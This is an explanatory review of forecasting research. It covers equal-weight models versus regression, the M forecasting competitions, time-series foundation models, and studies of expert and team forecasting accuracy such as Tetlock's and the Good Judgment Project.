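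Equal weights can fail badly even when all these conditions hold. An employer might have one good test, which correlates .60 with job performance, and nine nearly worthless facts about each applicant, which correlate .05 each. Suppose the ten are uncorrelated with one another and the employer has every sign right. The best weights give a correlation of .62, and the test alone gives .60. The equal-weight sum gives only .33, because nine-tenths of the weight goes to the nearly worthless facts.

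Wainer's theorem does not cover this case because the nine true weights are far below .25, and Wainer advises dropping predictors with so little influence. Dawes ended the 1972 talk by asking how weak a predictor must be before adding it does harm. By the formula for r, when predictors are unrelated, a new one improves an equal-weight sum only if its correlation with the outcome is more than about half the average correlation of the predictors already included. Burgess's 21 facts would have needed to meet roughly this standard, so someone had to choose them sensibly.

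### How much data does regression need?

Regression has to estimate every weight, and each estimate brings some error with it. Equal weights have no such error, but they miss whatever the best weights would have added. Regression wins once the sample is large enough for its estimation error to cost less than the equal weights' mistake. For correlations, the break-even number of people is roughly

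n ≈ (k − 1)(1 − R²) / (R² − r²)

where R is again the correlation from the best weights and r the one from equal weights. The formula has k − 1 instead of k because doubling all the weights doesn't change a correlation, so only their relative sizes matter. The table applies it to three invented cases with unrelated predictors.

| Predictors' correlations with the outcome | R² | r² | Break-even sample | People per predictor |
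|---|---|---|---|---|
| .35 and .25 | .185 | .180 | 163 | 82 |
| .40 and .20 | .200 | .180 | 40 | 20 |
| .60 and nine of .05 | .383 | .110 | 20 | 2 |

No single ratio of people to predictors is therefore right for every problem. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 or 20 people per predictor to beat equal weights, which fits the middle case. For the psychiatric patients, the correlations of .46 and .34 imply a break-even point of about 80 people, or only seven per test score. There were 861 patients, so regression was bound to predict better.

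Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed the problem mathematically in 1975. As Hogarth summarises it, they showed that under fairly general conditions, predictions made with equal weights correlate highly with those made with the best weights, and that equal weights can predict new cases better than regression. They still preferred fitted weights when a large sample showed that the true weights were unequal. Wainer disagreed and thought unequal weights were rarely worth using for prediction, however large the sample.

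Simulations have produced very different results. In *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, Newman (1977) found that regression predicted better than equal weights except when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample was smaller than about 50, and concluded that equal weights would seldom be appropriate.

Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and artificial data sets, worked out weights from each sample, and tested the weights on the whole set. They advised against using regression unless the errors were extremely small by the standards of social science or there were more than 100 observations per predictor. *Simpler Isn't Better* later repeated part of the study with assumptions meant to be more realistic for social science. It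 recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the very rare case where researchers already have strong knowledge of how the quantities in the model are related.

The three studies disagree mainly about which true weights are realistic. A forecaster who expects predictors of similar strength and a noisy outcome should want a great deal of data before fitting weights, while one who expects one or two predictors to dominate should fit them with less. *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares* (Davis-Stober, 2011) quantifies this dependence by calculating the proportion of possible true weights for which a fixed set outperforms fitted weights, given the sample size, the amount of error and the predictability of the outcome.

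A statistician's blog post, Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), criticizes equal weights for ignoring the data. That criticism is fair when there are plenty of data, but the post also says that a researcher with very few cases should not fit a regression and should instead use all of them to test a ready-made formula.

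Forecasters can also compromise between equal and fitted weights. Ridge regression, for example, fits weights to the data but pulls unstable ones towards zero. In Newman's simulations it always beat ordinary regression, although equal weights beat both in the one situation that favoured them. Software now fits such models in seconds, so equal weights are most useful as a benchmark or when there are no outcome data for fitting weights.

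### What the experts still contribute

An equal-weight formula needs someone to choose the predictors, measure them and say whether a higher value of each one should raise or lower the forecast. Dawes thinks experts are good at these tasks but bad at combining the information.

The best evidence is a 1972 study by Einhorn. Specialists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. The doctors rated several signs of disease on each slide and then judged the illness's overall severity. The overall judgments had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations had the wrong sign. But a regression that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate signs did predict survival.

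Hogarth, who reused the data for a doctoral thesis, stresses that only the doctors could measure those signs. The formula therefore depended on the doctors, but they took the study as an attack on their competence. Einhorn fitted the weights, so the study isn't evidence for equal weights, but it clearly separates skill at seeing the signs from skill at combining them.

Choosing the right predictors can depend more on common sense than on professional training. When a physician challenged Dawes to predict how well a married couple got along, Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. Harford notes that a model based on monthly rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple but useless. In data on 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference between the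 two rates correlated .40 with how happy they said they were, though neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor. A Texas study of 28 couples found a correlation of .81, but participants rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have influenced their ratings (one decided to divorce after seeing the totals).

Equal weights also helped settle a political dispute where there was no outcome to fit weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the one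 the police were using and was less likely to injure people than either that one or the proposed replacement. The city council accepted it. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

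## Do simple methods beat sophisticated ones at forecasting time series?

Burgess and Dawes had several facts about each person, but a shop that wants to forecast next month's sales may have only its past sales. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested forecasting methods on 111 time series. Simple smoothing was more accurate than the ARIMA models that many statisticians preferred.

The Royal Statistical Society published the paper, and the statisticians who discussed it were hostile. According to *M1 competition*, a short history by the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center, critics claimed that the results were impossible. Some suspected that the authors had used ARIMA badly. That suspicion was hard to answer while the same two people ran every method, so Makridakis began organising contests in which specialists submitted forecasts from methods they knew well. These are the M competitions,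 which run from M1 in 1982 to M6 in 2022–23.

### How the methods work

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and updates it whenever a new value arrives:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future period is the latest level. With α = 1 this is the no-change forecast, while a small α gives something close to a long-run average.

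With a starting level of 10 and α = 0.5, the same invented sales figures (10, 13, 12, 17, 18 and 20) move the level to 11.5, 11.75, 14.4, 16.2 and finally 18.1, so the forecast is 18.1 for next year and every year after. This is below the latest figure because smoothing lags behind a growing series.

To deal with growth, forecasters can smooth a second number, the trend, which is the growth per period. The damped trend method then shrinks this growth by a factor φ (between 0 and 1) in each successive period:

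forecast h periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

Suppose the level is 20, the trend is 2 a year and φ is 0.8. Sales then grow by 1.6 next year, 1.28 the year after and so on. They reach 25.4 in five years and never pass 28.

Theta averages two forecasts. One extends a straight line fitted to the whole history. The other comes from doubling each value's distance from that line and applying simple exponential smoothing to the result. In the example, the line rises by 2 a year and reaches 22 next year, while the smoothed forecast stays at 18.1. Their average is 20.1 next year and rises by 1 a year after that, half the slope of the line.

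| Method | Next year | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing (α = 0.5) | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| No change | 20 | 20 |
| Theta (α = 0.5) | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Damped trend (φ = 0.8) | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Constant trend | 22 | 30 |

ARIMA stands for "autoregressive integrated moving average". If the level of a series tends to wander, the modeller first replaces the series with its changes from one period to the next. The model then predicts each value from a weighted sum of earlier values and earlier forecast errors. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed a procedure for choosing how many earlier values and errors to include, which took a skilled analyst in the 1970s. Simple exponential smoothing is one member of the ARIMA family, so an ARIMA modeller could in principle always do as well as smoothing by picking that member whenever it was best. The contests tested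 whether modellers picked well in practice.

#### Why damping helps

The damped trend became one of the standard simple benchmarks for newer methods. Its success suggests that growth in business series often slows before the end of the forecast period, so a forecaster who extends a trend unchanged will tend to overshoot.

Damping also makes sense if nobody knows when the growth will stop. Suppose that growth of 2 a year has an 80% chance of continuing each year and otherwise ends for good. The expected increase is then 1.6 in the first year, 1.28 in the second and so on, as in the damped forecast. Actual sales would grow by 2 a year and then stop, but the damped curve is the best guess before anyone knows the stopping date.

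This result holds on average across many series, mostly forecast a few months or years ahead, so it can't show that a particular trend is about to slow. Still, anyone who extends a trend in full, whether in technology or sales, is in effect assuming that φ is 1, and should have a reason for it.

### M1 to M3

M1 used 1,001 time series, largely from business and economics. Its organisers held back the last values of each series and used several error measures to score how well 15 methods and nine variants predicted them. Simple exponential smoothing, applied after removing the seasonal pattern, had the lowest average percentage error overall.

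The organisers concluded that statistically sophisticated methods don't necessarily forecast better than simple ones. They also found that the ranking of the methods depended on the error measure and on how far ahead the forecasts went. Averaging the forecasts of several methods gave more accurate results than a typical one of those methods did alone.

M2 was much smaller and let forecasters use their judgment. They received new data and feedback in stages and could revise their forecasts, but their adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than purely statistical ones. The organisers had disguised the companies' figures by multiplying them by hidden constants, so the forecasters may not have had a fair chance to use what they knew.

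The M3 competition, published in 2000, tested 24 methods on 3,003 series. The methods included a neural network (a model that passes its inputs through layers of fitted weights) and several versions of ARIMA. Theta did best on the main measure, which expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value.

Some of the early findings no longer hold. A 2006 review of the field still found that neural networks and Box and Jenkins's ARIMA methods did poorly against the alternatives, but in their 2020 survey, Makridakis and colleagues report that both have become competitive. Neural networks improved when they had enormous collections of data to learn from. ARIMA improved because of better algorithms for choosing the model, which suggests that the ARIMA family had been sound and that people had been choosing badly within it.

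The survey also reran leading methods from M1, M3 and M4 on each other's data. The M1 winner did fairly well on the later series by percentage errors but poorly on a different measure. Theta was less competitive on M1 and M4 than on M3. On one of the three measures, a plain average of automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA came close to the best method on all three datasets. This average is more elaborate than any 1982 winner but far easier to run than the best method, a learned combination from M4.

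### M4 and M5: machine learning catches up

M4, which ended in 2018, used 100,000 series recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly, and its final comparison covered 61 methods. The organisers measured each method's error in two ways. The first was the percentage error used in M3. The second was the method's average absolute error divided by the typical error of a seasonal naive forecast on the past data. They divided each measure by the result for a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, then averaged the two ratios to get the score.

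The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl. Exponential smoothing tracked the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a neural network trained on many series at once modelled the rest. On the percentage measure, the hybrid was close to 10% more accurate than the contest's combination benchmark, according to *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020). That benchmark averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing, with no trend, a trend and a damped trend. The second-placed entry used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several standard methods. Most of the other leading entries combined statistical methods, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024).

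The pure machine-learning entries did worse than the three-method average. *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopaedic review, stresses that these entries learned from each series separately, whereas the top two learned across series. M4 therefore gave each side some support. Complex methods won, but only those built on simple ones, and most complex entries were less accurate than the benchmark.

Simple methods did much worse in M5. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores over about five and a half years, and teams had to forecast the next 28 days. With totals by department, store, state and so on, there were 42,840 series in all. The error measure divided each method's squared errors by those of a no-change forecast on past data, and series with higher dollar sales counted for more.

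*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams competed to forecast sales. More than half were less accurate than a forecast that sales would stay at the last day's figure. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best simple benchmark, which chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts. But the five winners all relied on machine learning, and each beat that benchmark by more than 20%.

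The winner, a South Korean undergraduate with little experience of forecasting, produced forecasts with 22.4% less error than the benchmark's. The student used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The entry contained 220 LightGBM models, and the forecast for each product in each store was an equal-weight average of six of them.

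#### What was different about M5

Most series in the earlier contests came from different fields and covered different dates, so a method usually had to learn everything from one short series. M5's series covered the same days in the same ten shops. A model could learn from all of them how Christmas or a price cut affects sales, then apply that to a product with only a few months of history. Forecasters call this cross-learning, and essentially all of the top 50 teams used it.

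Cross-learning fits one model to many series at once, which gives it more data for each parameter. Fitted weights forecast worse than equal weights when there are too few cases per weight, and a complicated model fitted to a hundred monthly figures has the same problem. In the M5 competition, a model could use up to 58 million daily figures (30,490 combinations of product and store over 1,913 days), enough to estimate a great many parameters.

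Teams also had data on prices, holidays, sporting events and the days when people could spend food benefits. Adding promotions and events made one benchmark version of exponential smoothing 6% more accurate and one of ARIMA 13% more accurate. These gains are too small to explain the winners' lead alone. Makridakis and colleagues think the rest probably came from cross-learning and from the trees' ability to capture nonlinear relationships, but the contest didn't test these separately.

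The advantage of machine learning also varied widely. The top 50 teams beat the best benchmark by an average of 40% on total sales across all the stores, but by only about 3% on sales of single products. Daily sales of one product in one shop include many zeros and a lot of random variation, so there is little pattern for a sophisticated model to detect.

In M5, 415 teams beat the best benchmark, but 672 would have done so if every team had been judged on its best submission instead of the one it chose. The organisers suspect that misleading results on the practice data led the other 257 to pick the wrong forecasts. A retailer can expect to gain from copying the winning method, but it can't count on beating exponential smoothing just by hiring a machine-learning team.

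### M6: stocks and funds

M6 turned to financial markets, which many economists expect nobody to beat consistently. Teams forecast 50 large American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that investors can buy like a share). Every four weeks, 12 times from March 2022, they chose a portfolio and gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth and so on. The benchmark forecast was a 20% probability for every fifth, and the benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

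*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) covers 163 teams that took part from the start. Of these, 38 (23.3%) forecast more accurately than the benchmark, and 47 (28.8%) earned a better return relative to risk than the equal-weight benchmark portfolio. Only 11 (6.7%) did both, and none of these 11 improved on the benchmark's forecasts by more than 2.2%. The organisers also give the portfolio share as about 32%, which excludes 15 teams that submitted the benchmark portfolio itself. This is one reason that figures for M6 vary.

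Teams with their own portfolios lost about 3% on average, while the benchmark gained 0.5%. A few teams earned around 30%, but with so many teams, some were bound to do well by luck. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) shows that a team with no special skill can even improve its chance of coming first by adjusting its portfolio to its current place in the ranking. For example, a team that is behind can take bets the leaders haven't taken, since it misses first prize whether it finishes tenth or last.

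Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment performance was only .04, which suggests that forecasting skill didn't produce the good portfolios. The teams that beat the forecasting benchmark were also overconfident. When they gave an outcome a probability above about 30%, it happened less often than they expected.

M6 isn't a clean test of simple against complex methods, because any kind of team could enter and many lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts in all 12 rounds, and 39 never updated their first ones. All five winners of the forecasting prize updated every round, but across all teams, the number of updates was only weakly related to performance.

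### Objections to the contests

Paul Newbold, a statistician, argued in 1983 that a single competition couldn't settle such a complicated question. The organisers responded by holding more, and Makridakis's institute says in its history that M1 to M3 proved the 1979 findings beyond a shadow of doubt, a claim that looks rash after M4 and M5. The repeated competitions showed that the early results weren't a fluke, but they also supported Newbold, because the winning method changed with the data. The most durable result is that combining forecasts helps, largely because their errors partly cancel. It held in M1, and the winner of M5 still used a plain average of several forecasts.

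The choice of error measure is a more practical worry, and specialists haven't agreed on the best one. The M5 organisers also ranked the top 50 teams and the best benchmark on each series and averaged the ranks. By this measure, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th. Both had concentrated on products with high sales, which counted more in the official score. That weighting is reasonable for a shop that cares about revenue, but the average ranks are more useful to a manager who wants decent forecasts for every product.

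A badly chosen measure can even favour a useless forecast. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated a product that sells in only about 30% of periods. Predicting zero sales every time gave the lowest average absolute error, but a shop that followed this forecast would never stock the product. To avoid this problem, M5's organisers had used squared errors, which favour forecasts of average sales.

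Critics have also complained that the series don't represent what forecasters face. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) notes that M4's series came mainly from business and didn't include sporadic sales. The organisers responded with M5, which includes many sporadic sales but comes from a single retailer. They admit that its findings may not apply to other fields. We therefore can't conclude from M3 that simple methods are best for a supermarket with millions of sales records, or from M5 that machine learning is best for a firm with six yearly figures.

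Finally, the contests included very few forecasts based on causal theories. In M1, M3 and M4 the organisers hid the identity of the series, so an economist who understood the steel industry, say, couldn't use that knowledge. A win for Theta over ARIMA is therefore evidence only about complexity. M5 provided prices and events, but its winners fed them into general-purpose software without a theory of how customers decide. In M6 teams knew every asset by name and could use any theory, but economic theory arguably supported the benchmark, since the efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information.

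### Pretrained models in 2026

M5's winners trained their models on the series they had to forecast. Researchers have since built time-series foundation models, which learn from a huge collection of other series and can then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and learned from more than a trillion data points, including web traffic, search trends and artificial series.

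Models trained on much of the world's public data are hard to test fairly, because that data may contain the test series, including the values the models are supposed to predict. The test is then no longer out of sample, and a model could score well by memory. M4's test values, for instance, have been public since 2018. Removing the test series from the training data may not be enough, because other series from the same months can reveal that a recession or a pandemic was coming.

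Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues on how often pretrained models are tested on data they were trained on. Of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models, only about 6% had never appeared in any of the models' training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

#### A test on artificial data

Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, such as seasonal sales, a sudden jump and growth that levels off. Each series had 24 to 200 values, and the methods predicted the next 12. No model could have memorised these series, though TimesFM-3 may have trained on similar artificial ones.

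TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and the classical methods shared the other 20. Its main strength was that its error never exceeded 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one combination. Four other pretrained models also had worst-case errors of about 2.2 times the best method's or more.

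This advantage partly depends on the benchmark. The classical methods failed worst on seasonal series with only 24 monthly values, where the seasonal naive forecast did best because the researchers had given it the 12-month period. In a later variant, the classical methods had to detect the period. This made the seasonal naive forecast much worse, so the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for automatic ARIMA.

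The 24-month series also show why the right type of model can forecast poorly. Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated some of them from an exponential smoothing process with a yearly season, then let standard software choose an exponential smoothing model. With only two years of data, the software never chose a seasonal model, and its error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. On simpler short series, automatic ARIMA had errors 10% to 14% larger than an ARIMA model whose correct form the researchers supplied. Choosing the form from limited data adds error even with modern software, and it was probably no easier for the modellers of 1979.

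With four or more years of data, the ranking reversed. On one type of seasonal series, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. Its worst-case error was also smaller for forecasts 25 to 48 months ahead. In one set of series that had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by the end of the forecast period. Repeating past values would have been far more accurate.

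#### Real data

The pretrained models scored among the better 2018 entries on 1,000 of M4's monthly series. The scores below are relative to the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, and lower is better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| M4's second-placed entry | 0.831 |
| M4's winner | 0.848 |
| Median of four statistical methods (sixth in M4) | 0.858 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
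| Average of three smoothing methods | 0.911 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Seasonally adjusted no change | 1.000 |

TimesFM-3 is about as accurate as the entries that came fifth to seventh in M4 and less accurate than the top four. Doing this without tuning for each series is an achievement, but a median of four statistical methods from 2018 is just as accurate. The sample includes only series with long histories. When the researchers gave every method only the last 24 months of each series, TimesFM-3 was about 5% more accurate than the best classical method, though they didn't test whether chance could explain the gap.

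Google's documentation indicates that TimesFM-3 didn't train on these M4 series, but nobody outside the company can be sure. The researchers also tested the methods on 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than the real-world training data that Google lists for the model. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error (0.54, against 0.61 for TimesFM-3), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because the model extended a recent movement much too far. For example, it did this with the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates. Damping would have helped in cases like this.

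#### How much data makes up for pretraining?

Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much data a classical method needs to forecast as well as a pretrained model. They compared six older pretrained models with the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a tree-based machine-learning method. They fitted the classical methods to between 2% and 100% of the training data in each of 30 datasets.

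On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the classical methods however much data they had. On six others, including exchange rates and an American economic series, a classical method beat it with 5% of the data or less. On the remaining eight, a classical method needed at least 20% of the data to beat it.

Several choices in the study favour the pretrained models. The datasets are public and had appeared in earlier benchmarks, so the models' training data may have included some of them. Tan Jerome and Simon fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA to at most the latest 200 values, even when thousands were available. They also averaged each large collection, such as M4's monthly series, into a single series, which removes much of the noise that forecasters normally face.

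Their practical advice is more cautious than the count of 16 wins suggests. For seasonal series with fewer than 700 training values, they recommend a pretrained model when only a small part of the history is available. Training the model further on such a short series usually didn't help and could raise the error by up to 52%. For other series they found no reliable rule. A classifier used a dataset's length, seasonality, noise and memory to predict which of the three groups it belonged to. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the largest group. They therefore advise forecasters to run a small trial on their own data.

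## Do experts on politics and society beat simple extrapolation?

The M competitions mostly gave experts on politics or the economy little chance to use what they knew. Philip Tetlock tested such experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The blog post *the dismal performance* (2010), which quotes an article on the study, lists journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts among them. Tetlock asked them questions such as whether Quebec would secede from Canada.

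A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The blog post reports 82,361 predictions and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports about 28,000, but the figures agree if the larger one counts each outcome's probability separately.

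### Calibration and discrimination

Tetlock scored experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who always gives the base rate, meaning the share of past cases in which the event happened, will be well calibrated but won't discriminate at all.

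For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score combines the two:

average Brier score = q(1 − q) + calibration error − discrimination

Here q is the fraction of all the events that happened. The other terms are based on grouping the forecasts by their stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that fraction and q.

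Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen. An expert gives 40 of the 100 events a 90% chance, and 28 of them happen. The expert gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 12 of them happen. The calibration error is 0.022 and the discrimination is 0.060, so the score is 0.24 + 0.022 − 0.060 = 0.202. This beats the 0.24 of someone who says 40% every time. If the expert had said 100% and 0% instead, the discrimination would still have been 0.060, but overconfidence would have raised the calibration error to 0.060 and the score to 0.24, eliminating the expert's advantage.

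The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowledge of a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. The best forecasts came from generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of other variables. These models beat the experts by a wide margin, so the study is stronger evidence for using statistical models over expert judgment than for keeping those models simple.

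Only the experts' style of reasoning clearly separated the better forecasters from the worse. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they applied one big idea to everything, and foxes if they pieced together many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Perhaps the errors of a fox's several rough theories partly cancel, as in a forecast combination, while a hedgehog whose big idea is wrong keeps making the same mistake. A hedgehog's theory can be very simple, so simplicity alone doesn't make a forecast good.

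### Was Tetlock's test fair?

*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the same data, reports that reviewers often made the experts look worse than they were. It describes a more mixed result, with experts struggling to beat base rates on particular subjects, such as how often leaders lose power.

The choice of questions may have favoured extrapolation. Most things don't change much in a year or two, so a rule that predicts more of the same will usually be right. But governments consult experts partly to hear about the exceptions, which such a rule can never predict. Averaging the scores also gives the end of apartheid no more weight than a small change in a growth rate. These are good reasons not to replace every expert with a trend line, but they don't show that the experts could predict the exceptions. An expert who did so without many false alarms would have beaten the rule.

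Most of the questions were also about the next one, three or five years. A theory about population growth or the spread of nuclear technology might only be useful over decades. Tetlock asked some longer-range questions about national borders and nuclear weapons, but they couldn't be fully resolved until 2022.

### Social trends during the pandemic

Tetlock's experts mostly forecast events. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of trends. Each of 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 topics, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, the teams forecast the next 12 monthly values for the topics they chose. In November, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the last six of those months.

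The researchers compared these forecasts with the historical average, a random walk and a linear trend. The scientists clearly beat all three benchmarks on only one topic in the first round and five in the second. Beating all three is a demanding test because nobody knew beforehand which benchmark would do best. The scientists did better than the average of the three benchmarks on three topics in the first round and seven in the second. But even compared with the five best forecasts on each topic, the linear trend had a smaller error about half the time.

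In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts. The scientists beat them on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender bias, but did no better on the other eight topics.

Gender bias and positive emotion on social media were the easiest topics to forecast, while party politics, negative emotion and bias against African Americans were among the hardest. Series that had fluctuated more in the past tended to be harder to forecast. Many series moved sharply in the first months of the pandemic and then drifted back, so the forecasts from May 2020 were less accurate for the first six months than for the next six.

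About half of the teams used no statistical model and relied on intuition or theory. Teams that used past data were more accurate overall and did no worse on any topic. Among the statistical models, simpler ones did better, and adding assumptions about the course of COVID-19 didn't help. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered a forecasting contest before, but a team's confidence didn't predict its accuracy.

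These differences were small. The topic accounted for most of the variation that the researchers could explain, while the teams' methods and backgrounds accounted for only about 4% of the total variation. The teams also chose their own methods, so the better forecasters may just have preferred simple models.

### Thousands of facts about each family

Having more data made little difference to researchers' forecasts in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers could use 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families in the Fragile Families study, which follows children born in large American cities around 2000. The variables came from tests, home visits and interviews with parents, teachers and the children, collected until the children were nine.

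The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and the family's hardship, eviction, job loss and job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers reported accuracy as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

where the average comes from the families whose outcomes the teams could see. A score of 0 means no improvement on that average, and 1 means perfect predictions.

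Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and for hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. The benchmark was a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. It was only slightly less accurate than the best entries and beat many of the others. An expert had chosen the four variables, so the benchmark used knowledge of the subject. Like a no-change forecast, it also used the child's earlier result.

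Estimation error may explain part of this. The teams had about 2,100 families with known outcomes and six variables for every family, while the benchmark had more than 500 families for every variable. But many teams used machine-learning methods designed for prediction, and their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The teams mispredicted the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, so averaging the entries helped little.

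Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data. Salganik and colleagues say that either social scientists understand these lives poorly, or prediction is a bad measure of understanding, or their theories are correct but don't yet explain why the outcomes are so unpredictable. To illustrate the second possibility, suppose that losing a job doubles a family's risk of eviction from 3% to 6%. A researcher with enough data could establish this, and it would matter for policy, but 94 of every 100 families that lost a job would still keep their homes.

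### Armed conflict

Forecasters of war face a similar problem, because most places are at peace most of the time. In a challenge that the research project VIEWS organised in 2023–24, teams forecast monthly deaths from armed conflict in 13,110 grid cells covering Africa and the Middle East. Fewer than 0.4% of the cells had any such deaths in an average month.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) presents the entry that ranked first at this level in live forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. The entry used collections of decision trees to estimate first the chance of any deaths in a cell and then the number of deaths. The table gives the error of its main version in six earlier test years. The measure extends the average absolute error to forecasts that give a range of possible death tolls, and lower values are better.

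| Year | Tree model | Zero deaths everywhere | Past year's deaths in the cell and its neighbours | Latest month's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.386 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.144 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.165 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 1.457 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 9.750 |

The model performed best every year, but it beat a forecast of peace everywhere by only about 1% to 12%. The gaps are small partly because correct predictions of no violence dominate the average. Among countries with some violence that year, the model's average rank was better than any benchmark's.

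In 2023, the no-change forecast (last column) had an error more than 40 times as large as that of predicting zero, an equally simple method. It presumably did so badly because it projected an extremely violent month across the whole year.

Complexity did help in this contest, as a simple logistic regression the team also tried for the first step did two to three times worse than the trees. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports clearer gains for a neural network called HydraNet, which substantially beat a no-change forecast on most measures. HydraNet used only the pattern of past violence in space and time. On the study's main measure, it still beat an older VIEWS model that also used political and economic indicators, so its success did not depend on a theory of why wars start.

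### Selecting and training better forecasters

People can forecast political events much better than Tetlock's average expert did. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament for five teams and a control group. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions as mostly geopolitical, with answers due one month to a year later. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%, which excluded many that forecasters could easily get right by predicting no change.

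The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), its best methods for combining forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, across more than 200 questions.

Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* reports how much each method improved accuracy. About an hour of training in probability and common biases improved it by roughly 10%, and teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project then put the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own, and their accuracy improved by about 50%. With all these methods combined, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The control forecast was a plain average of many people's answers, so averaging alone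 can't explain that lead.

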